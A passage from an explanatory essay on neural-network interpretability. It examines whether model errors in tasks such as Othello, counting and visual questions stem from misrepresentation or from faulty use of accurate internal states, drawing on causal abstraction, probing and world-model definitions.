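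The team compared two vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. The vision-language models did well when they saw the drawing. When they saw only the program, they did far worse, and no better than the text-only models.

The paper's probes suggest that the models didn't form visual representations for text, although its title describes a failure to use them. Linear probes recovered the numbers of shapes about as well from the vision-language models as from the text-only ones. A second kind of probe, which tried to match the model's state for each program with a separate vision network's encoding of the drawing, also did about equally well on both. Both kinds of model did better than untrained networks, so some information about the shapes was present, but visual training had added nothing to it.

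This case shows that a network can have the information without having a model. The coordinates in the program completely determine the drawing, yet the network had no more of a picture than one that had never been trained on images. It could represent such a drawing when shown one, but that ability doesn't mean it had formed an accurate state here that later layers ignored.

The remedy also differed from the one that worked for the grids. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of the vision-language model to produce, from the program alone, the activations it would have had if shown the drawing. Its answers to the text questions improved, even for drawings more complex than those in training, although the researchers never gave it the correct shape counts. It could already count shapes from a visual state, so after learning to form a similar state from text, it needed no training in how to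 use that state.

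## Where the representation ends and its use begins

In the shape-counting study, the researchers could separate forming a state from using it because they knew which activations the model computes when given a drawing. Most networks have no such boundary between the two. In a transformer, almost every layer both uses the output of earlier computation and produces input for later computation.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* reports that when Llama-3.2-3B counts ten apples, the leading number is 10 just before the MLP in layer 26 changes it to 14. This error is faulty use of an accurate count if we treat the state before that MLP as the model's count, but misrepresentation if we treat the state after it as the count.

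### A chain with three stages

A hypothetical Othello network has three stages. The first turns the list of moves into a board, the second works out from the board which moves are legal, and the third picks one of the legal moves. As before, B4 holds a black disc and A4 is illegal, but the network plays A4. The table shows what happens if exactly one stage fails.

| Stage at fault | Board | List of legal moves | Error relative to the board | Error relative to the list |
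|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B4 is white | includes A4 | misrepresentation | misrepresentation |
| Second | B4 is black | includes A4 | faulty use | misrepresentation |
| Third | B4 is black | leaves out A4 | faulty use | faulty use |

The two descriptions differ only when the second stage is at fault. Such cases are more common in longer chains, because a mistake in the middle is a faulty use of every state before it and makes the states after it wrong.

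The distinction stops being useful at the two ends of the chain. The input is an accurate record of the moves, so every illegal move is a faulty use of the input. If the final scores represent which moves are legal, every illegal move also involves a misrepresentation by the scores. A definite claim therefore has to name the state it is about. "The network has the right board but the wrong list of legal moves" describes the second row completely, so we don't need to decide whether the error is one of representation or of use.

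But this description assumes that the network has a board and a list, and that we know which activations make up each of them.

### Finding the variable that went wrong

Researchers can test such assumptions using causal abstraction. A researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, as a set of variables with rules for computing each one from earlier ones. The researcher then maps each variable to some part of the network's activations. To test the map, the researcher swaps one variable's value between runs (an interchange intervention) and compares each output with the algorithm's prediction.

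In the Othello chain, the researcher could copy the board representation from a position where B4 is white into the run where B4 is black. According to the algorithm, A4 should now count as legal. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

If a map passes this test, the researcher can use it to locate an error. Let *v* be the value that a variable takes when the network processes an input *x*, and let *v*\*(*x*) be the value it should have for that input. Let *f* be the variable's rule. The researcher can then check two things:

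- whether the value is right: *v* = *v*\*(*x*)
- whether the value follows from the earlier ones: *v* = *f*(actual values of the earlier variables).

If the first stage is at fault, the board fails both checks. The list is also wrong, but it follows correctly from the wrong board, so it fails only the first check. If the second stage is at fault, the board passes both checks and the list fails both. The list is wrong in both cases, but the second check shows where the error began.

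In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Harding, Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard apply this approach to a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and a final step that compares the two.

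They built a small network by hand that follows this algorithm. It encodes each object as a number, and for each pair it has two units, which compute

max(0, first − second) and max(0, second − first).

Both units are 0 if the objects match, and if they differ, one unit is positive and the other is 0. So the variable "the faces match" corresponds to whether the two units for the faces are equal. Trained networks rarely represent variables this simply. In one that had learned the puzzle, each variable was spread over many neurons, so Geiger and others found the variables only after rotating the space of activations.

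Suppose a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly, but one pair of different faces puts it in the state it normally enters for matching faces. Shown these faces with two identical diamonds, it answers "yes" when it should answer "no". The last step worked correctly, since it compared two apparent matches. The error was in the variable for the faces, which had the wrong value, so the network misrepresented them.

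However, another algorithm fits this network better, one that replaces "the faces match" with "the faces match, or they are this particular pair". Under that algorithm, every variable has the value it should have, and the network misrepresents nothing. This resembles Cummins's worry that a faulty chess machine might be a perfect player of "schess".

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation. It may be more useful for predicting what the network will do. Also, if a larger system treats the wrong answer as a mistake and corrects it, the simpler algorithm describes what those corrections push the network towards. Training corrects mistakes in this way, though it has usually ended by the time anyone studies the network. They accept that misrepresentation seems possible only if we are allowed to prefer an algorithm that fits the network less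 well.

### Algorithms that disagree about the fault

Two algorithms can also fit a network equally well and place the same error in different variables. In another of Geiger, Harding and Icard's examples, one part of a circuit records whether the shapes match. A second part computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part is dedicated to the faces, but we can infer whether they match from the answer and whether the shapes match, so a suitable map still recovers that variable from the circuit.

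Suppose the shapes match, the faces differ, and the second part wrongly produces "yes". Under the map, matching shapes and a "yes" imply that the faces match, so the circuit seems to misrepresent the faces and then compare the pairs correctly. But if we describe the circuit by its own parts, it never had a state for the faces and computed the answer wrongly.

One reason to prefer the second description is that the researcher can't intervene on the mapped variables just by changing a value. To change "the shapes match" without changing "the faces match", the researcher has to replace the rule the second part follows. Geiger, Harding and Icard still count this as a legitimate intervention, but they doubt that every such map gives a good explanation.

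*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed that trained networks can have the same problem, using networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two candidate algorithms both fitted this network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and each fitted in several places. Swapping activations therefore could not show which steps the network used or where it carried them out. Fewer candidates might fit a larger network, but nobody can check every possibility in a large one.

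### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The choice of map matters even more if the map can be as complicated as we like. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that for any given output each layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

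These assumptions make the result less surprising. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a complicated enough map can compute any variable's value from them, whether or not the network does. After a swap, the map can also convert the new values into whatever activations produce the output the algorithm predicts, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

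The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, but a researcher can write the network's errors into the algorithm. For example, one Othello algorithm might get the board wrong whenever the network plays an illegal move, while another might always get the board right but make mistakes when listing the legal moves. If both reproduce the network's moves exactly, unrestricted maps can fit both to the network. The same illegal move then results from a misrepresented board under one algorithm and from faulty use of an accurate board under the other.

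Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted even untrained models perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complicated maps, the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. An untrained model has learned nothing about who gives what to whom, so a perfect fit can't show that it has a state for this.

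### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The usual reason is that later layers can easily read information in linear form. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps followed the model's progress on the task more closely, though they sometimes scored higher than the model. However, some small networks store information in nonlinear form, which a researcher using only linear maps would miss.

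One could instead allow more complicated maps and report how accuracy rises with complexity. An algorithm is then more credible if it needs only a simple map. But Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much added accuracy justifies a more complicated map. Researchers who used probes had the same debate earlier and never settled it.

A map should also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar test for a child who has solved the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she uses the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also solve the puzzle with arrows. If she can tell the arrows apart but can't solve it, her state for the faces represents at most "same expression", not sameness in general.

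Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a stricter standard, which requires the steps of an explanation to closely match the network's activations at every layer. They also argue that each network has only one ideal explanation of this kind. Méloux and colleagues tested weaker criteria, so their results don't refute this claim. Even a unique layer-by-layer explanation would leave part of the boundary problem unsolved. It would show at which layer the count of apples went wrong, but not whether to treat the count before or after that layer as the model's own.

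Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead when one direction in the activations tracks a fact and an unrelated direction affects the output. A map can combine the two, so that swapping the fact appears to change the output. They trained a map on Pythia-1B for an absurd grammar rule in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Swapping the subject's gender under this map shifted the model towards the other verb form, although the model does not follow this rule. The dormant pathways discussed earlier work in a similar way, but here the direction that affects the verb can be one that the model normally uses.

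The same study gives a case that a researcher could easily take for a real mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B has to carry a one when it adds 27 and 64, but not when it adds 18 and 11. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations could not reliably produce this effect, but a map with slightly more freedom could.

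Yet the model could add almost as well without the two dimensions found with the map. Removing them lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions caused no drop on average. The team acknowledges that other parts of the model may have compensated. But if the model had answered 81 by itself, a researcher who trusted the map would have looked for the fault in the carry or in the step that adds it, when the model may have used neither.

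The team therefore recommends checking more than the accuracy of swaps. Removing the mapped directions tests whether the network depends on them. Researchers can also compare the direction that separates the inputs with the one that changes the output. These two directions could be aligned for the genuine rule that singular subjects take "is", but they were at right angles for the gender rule and the carry.

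### Content as an explanatory gloss

If no restriction picks out a single algorithm, the boundary between representation and use may depend partly on what we want to explain. The philosopher Frances Egan defends a general view of this kind in *How to Think about Mental Content*. She separates a theory of how a mechanism computes from what she calls an intentional gloss, which describes the mechanism's states as being about things in the world. The gloss connects the computation to the ability we want to explain.

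One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision that smooths an image and measures how sharply the light changes from point to point. We gloss its output as representing changes in light because we want to explain sight. The same computation could form part of a system for hearing, and we would then gloss its output as representing something about sound.

Egan also imagines a mechanism that responds to the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism responds to shadows and helps its owner see. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers on Earth would find this less helpful than "edges", but it would not be false. Egan draws the same conclusion about the frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. She calls it "something of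 a fool's errand" to look for the one correct content of the frog's state, which Millikan and Neander disagree about.

On this view, misrepresentation exists only relative to a task. If a shadow in dim light puts a visual mechanism in the state that edges usually cause, the mechanism misrepresents the shadow as an edge, but it is computing the same function as always. Likewise, a trained network that plays an illegal move in a game still carries out its arithmetic correctly unless the hardware fails, so we can call the move an error only because we wanted legal ones.

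When the second stage of the Othello chain is at fault, the purpose of the explanation can then decide whether to call the error misrepresentation or misuse of an accurate representation. Suppose one engineer uses the network's internal board to show the game on a screen, and another uses its list of legal moves to give hints to beginners. The first can correctly say that the network misuses an accurate board, while the second can correctly say that the list misrepresents the rules.

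For Egan, a structure has its content only because the system uses it in a way that helps with the task, so we can't assign contents however we like. Correspondence with the world is not enough. This makes her view harder to apply to persistent failure, because in her examples she starts with something a creature does well and asks how it does it. If a network always misreads one of its internal states, that state explains no success, so Egan would have little reason to assign it a content for that task. Harding's criteria lead to a similar result.

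The two engineers would see the same effects from an edit, whatever they called the error. This is a reply to a critic who could object that Egan's account makes a network's errors depend on who is looking at it. If the first stage is at fault, correcting either the board or the list stops the network from playing A4. If the second stage is at fault, correcting the list works, but setting the board to its true value changes nothing because the board was already right. If the third stage is at fault, neither edit helps.

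Researchers would still have to agree on which activations to change, because "correct the board" assumes a map from activations to board states. If they specify the edit as particular numbers at a particular layer, its effect on the move is a fact about the network. The further claim that the edit corrected the board depends on how accurate the map is.

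## What each kind of error implies for claims about world models

Saying that an edit corrected a network's internal board assumes that the network has one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, by Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, defines when a network has a world model. With this definition, we can work out how each kind of error affects the claim that a network has one.

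### What counts as a world model

The definition cuts a network in two at some layer. For Othello-GPT, the pieces would be these:

| Symbol | Role | In Othello |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | the world | a game in progress |
| α | turns the world into input | writes down the moves |
| *f*<sub>1</sub> | the early layers | turn the moves into activations |
| *f*<sub>2</sub> | the later layers | turn the activations into scores for the next move |
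| φ | gives the true description of the world | labels each square "mine", "theirs" or empty |
| *g* | reads a description from the activations | a probe for those labels |

The network contains a world model if the probe's description matches the true one:

accuracy: *g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

This equation alone is too easy to satisfy. A complicated enough *g* could replay the game by itself, and we could define φ as whatever *g* outputs. Both functions must therefore come from a class of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance. Usually *g* is linear, and φ is something a person can easily understand.

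The model must also be learned, meaning that no equally simple function can read it directly from the input. Word co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of which capital belongs to which country, so a network that receives such statistics may have learned no geography. Othello-GPT meets this condition better because Garg's simple predictor, which ignored colour changes, got far fewer squares right than the probe did.

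To count as emergent, a world model must also be impossible to read from the network's output with a simple function. If a network's task is to classify the sentiment of a review, finding sentiment inside it is unsurprising. Likewise, the board representations in half of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models are not emergent, because those models were trained to output the board.

None of this requires the later layers to use the model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations in two parts, where the first part contains a world model and the later layers look only at the other. They call a model causal if it also meets a condition on the output. Let *z* be the activations and let *h* pick out one aspect of the output, such as whether A4 gets a high score. There must be a rule ψ that gives this aspect from the model alone:

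use: *h*(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*)) = ψ(*g*(*z*)).

The aspect must also vary between inputs. Their example is a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. Fixing the neuron at one value produced positive text and at another, negative text, so this world model is causal. It is incomplete because the neuron does not determine the next character.

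Finally, a model may be local, meaning the equations hold only for some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. They also expect the equations to hold only approximately, since a network may combine a world model with heuristics.

These conditions rule out much of the evidence from counting tasks. The number of apples in a list is a simple sum over the input and is also the answer the task requires, so a count is neither learned nor emergent in this sense. In Llama-3.2-3B, other influences on the output may well outweigh a roughly correct count, but that would be little evidence about world models.

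### What each error breaks

| Error | Accuracy equation | Use equation | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | fails | can hold | The model is wrong about this input. If this happens often, the network has no model of this part of the world. |
| Outweighed state | holds | fails where the competing signal wins | The network has a causal model that explains only some of its outputs. |
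| Unread state | holds | fails when a researcher edits the state | The network contains a model but doesn't use it. |
| Misread state | holds | can hold, with a wrong rule ψ | The network has a model and uses it badly. |

Surprisingly, a network can misread its internal state and still have a world model, because the definition does not require ψ to be the right rule. A network that gives A4 a high score exactly when its internal board has a black disc on B4 would have a causal world model and would misuse it every time. Conversely, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out, a program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table plays without error but has no model of the game. The rate of correct answers alone therefore does not establish whether a system has a world model.

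The use equation can also hold by coincidence for a state that the network never reads. Suppose the network stores the board twice and the later layers read only one copy. On every real game the two copies match, so the output will still follow from the unread one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore suggest testing the equation on activations that no input produces. This requires editing the activations, and edits outside the normal range can activate dormant pathways.

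A network can have an accurate world model and still give a wrong answer, either because it uses the model incorrectly or because other influences on its output outweigh the model. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the network has no model. Nor does decoding a state from the network's activations show that the network uses a model, since its output may not depend on that state.

### Competence and performance

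Psychologists and linguists have long warned against inferring a missing ability from a wrong answer. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that tests of machines should respect this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so clumsy hands may explain the dropping. Some machine errors have similar explanations. The image classifier AlexNet labels certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd, but it has to pick a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels picked the same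 one as AlexNet more often than chance would predict.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three ways in which a language model can fail despite being competent:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. Models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".
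- The model may have too little computation. One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated steps. Asked what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars, it favoured "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- Another mechanism may interfere. A small transformer learned a general method for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, but for a while its memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums.

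The last case is close to an outweighed state. The glow-stick case is different, because the model may not yet have formed the right state when it stopped. A competent system can therefore misrepresent something on a particular occasion. Conversely, a network that always misreads an accurate state lacks competence at that task.

Millière and Rathkopf also propose a test for when the cause of a failure excuses it. A failure counts against the system's competence if it comes from the parts that normally produce success, but not if it comes from parts that play no role in success. By this test, the late MLP that Ait Hou and colleagues studied in Qwen is a weak excuse for the model's miscounts. Reversing it spoiled more counts than it corrected, so the MLP also contributes to the model's correct counts.

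### Critics of the distinction

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the idea that language models fail by misusing accurate knowledge. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes him as saying that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". One reason to agree is that a speaker's grammar and memory seem to be separate, whereas the same weights produce everything a network does. The paper responds that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can be treated as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) leaves open whether this distinction applies to language models.

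Critics also object to treating successes as more informative than failures. Defenders of this practice argue that one success proves that some network can do a task, while a failure may only reflect the limits of current technology. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that a success proves this only if no shortcut can pass the test, and that networks readily find shortcuts.

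Success after retraining also does not by itself show that a network already had an ability. Many image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". When researchers trained such networks on images whose texture did not indicate the category, the networks labelled by shape instead. Firestone concludes that the networks had already been able to use shape, but that their original training had not required it. However, retraining changes the weights, so it may have created the ability.

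### When every failure has an excuse

A critic can object that the claim of faulty use is unfalsifiable, because a defender could attribute every wrong answer to the layers that read the internal model. In the simple network whose score is *m* = *a*·*s* + *b*·*c*, any error is compatible with a correct state *s* if the defender can choose the cue *c* and its weight *b* after seeing the error. Under the local condition, a defender could also avoid counterexamples by restricting the claim to the inputs on which the network succeeds.

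In an example Yetman discusses, BERT tends to judge that one sentence follows from another if it uses only words from the other. By this heuristic, "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". The heuristic explains the error without assuming that BERT represents who chased whom. But someone defending the claim that BERT has an accurate internal model could easily say that it does represent this, and that the shared words outweigh the representation.

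*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that we may credit a model with an ability despite a failure only if we have a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than saying the model lacks the ability. This rule is reasonable but needs a standard for "better", and the natural one is whether the explanation makes risky predictions. Someone who claims that other influences on a network's output outweigh its accurate internal model should commit to four such predictions before running the tests.

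First, a probe should find the right state on the items that the network gets wrong. This prediction can fail. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes language models trained on synthetic school mathematics problems, with probes for whether the model treats a quantity as needed next and ready to compute. The models' errors were mostly misrepresentations, because when a model calculated the wrong quantity, its internal state had usually marked that quantity as needed or ready when it was not. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step.

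The defender should also name the competing signal and say which inputs will trigger it. If the state is instead unread or misread, there may be no competing signal, so the defender should name the missing connection or the wrong rule.

If an error is blamed on a particular internal signal, removing that signal should repair the answer. This prediction failed in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies a phase of training in which language models do worse than chance because they favour a name that the prompt repeats. A probe could decode a direction that marked the repetition, but removing that direction made the predictions worse, in proportion to how much of it the researchers removed. Replacing certain attention heads did improve the predictions, which supports the paper's explanation that these heads copy the repeated name.

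The last prediction is that the network uses the same state for other tasks. A model of the board should affect every move that depends on the board, so a state that influences only one move might be a heuristic for that move. The edits to Othello-GPT meet this requirement within the game. The apple count in Llama-3.2-3B roughly meets the other three predictions, but the evidence for it comes only from counting. A state that the network doesn't read for one task can meet the requirement only if the network reads it for another. Otherwise, someone defending the world model can claim only that the activations contain the information.

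A defender also has to accept a negative result when no other explanation for the failure remains. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to tell whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but stayed at or near chance when they had to tell whether two shapes were the same. The networks had only two answers to choose from, so a restricted list of labels could not explain the failure, and Firestone concluded that the deficit was real. His conclusion applies to the networks tested, not to the much larger ones that followed.

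### Which remedies should work

If a wrong internal state and faulty use of an accurate one are distinct faults, they should respond to different repairs. In the table, a "retrained read-out" means retraining the layers that turn a state into an answer while keeping the layers that form the state fixed.

| Fault | More training data | A changed prompt | A retrained read-out | An edit to a component |
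|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | helps if it improves the layers that form the state | helps if it makes the fact easier to represent | fails, unless the state is wrong in a consistent way | helps only where the state forms |
| Outweighed state | helps if the examples set the cue against the state | helps if it removes the cue | helps | suppressing the cue helps |
| Unread state | helps if the task rewards reading the state | helps if the layers can already read it in some contexts | helps | suppressing other signals is not enough |
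| Misread state | helps if the examples expose the wrong rule | helps only if it triggers a better rule | helps | reversing the faulty component helps |

These entries are mostly predictions. None of the studies discussed so far planted a known fault in a network and then tried all four remedies on it.

More training data can help with every kind of fault, so an improvement is weak evidence about which one was present. In the chess models of Balogh and Jelasity, training on 10 million random games instead of 500,000 cut the failure rate from 42% to 17% when a model in effect played itself, but the strongest attack still nearly always succeeded. The models' internal boards may have become more accurate, or the models may have learned better rules for common positions. For letter counting, Datta and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or extra supervision aimed at the errors they found.

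The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two kinds of error comes from models that answer questions about images. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often did little better than chance on tasks such as judging depth, although a direct read-out from their visual encoders did much better. The paper considered three explanations. The first was that visual information fades inside the model, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the read-out from the encoder. The second was that the prompt was poorly worded, but training a prefix for the prompt helped only somewhat. The third was that the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives, and fine-tuning it helped more than fine-tuning any other part.

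This pattern fits faulty use much better than misrepresentation. It does not show which form of faulty use was responsible, because retraining the later layers should help with all of them. Fu and colleagues also found that the answers reflected the biases models show without a picture, which suggests that a competing signal contributed. Because a language model has many layers, fine-tuning it may have created new states as well as improved how it reads the old ones.

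A probe is a small retrained read-out. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear probes on the visual encoders of two small models solved two simple tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about crossing lines, with at least 99.47% accuracy. A new read-out could therefore answer those questions, but the probe learned each task separately. Training that carries over to new material is more impressive. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that image models compare things much better when they can name them, but that training them directly on the comparison task gave them skills that transferred to unfamiliar shapes. They had apparently learned a more general way to use visual detail, not just the answers for the training shapes.

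If a network never formed a suitable internal state from the information, a better read-out alone should not correct the error. The shape-counting study by Singh and colleagues supports this, since training the model to form the missing state was enough to improve its counts.

Changing the prompt leaves the weights alone, so a success shows that the network already had some way to do the task. The new prompt may also have changed the network's state, as the worked examples in the word-grid task illustrate. An intervention in *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) is similarly ambiguous. It uses the model's own attention to highlight the relevant parts of an image and mask others, and it improved accuracy in several families of models without training. Liu et al. take this as evidence that the models had encoded the right details but underused them. However, the masking could also help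 a model form a clearer state.

Editing components gives the most specific evidence. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters make mistakes with balanced parentheses in code. It found that many attention heads and neurons independently push the model towards an answer. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, and errors occur when unreliable ones dominate. The paper's steering method raised some models' accuracy on the task from 0% to around 100% without harming their general coding ability.

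Such a large improvement without damage elsewhere is hard to explain if those models had no sound mechanism for the task, and it is much stronger evidence of one than the partial repairs in the counting studies. But a component that reliably favours the right closing parenthesis need not represent how many parentheses are open. To show that other components outweigh an accurate internal model, and not just a reliable heuristic, researchers would have to find the number of open parentheses in the activations and show that changing it changes the answer.
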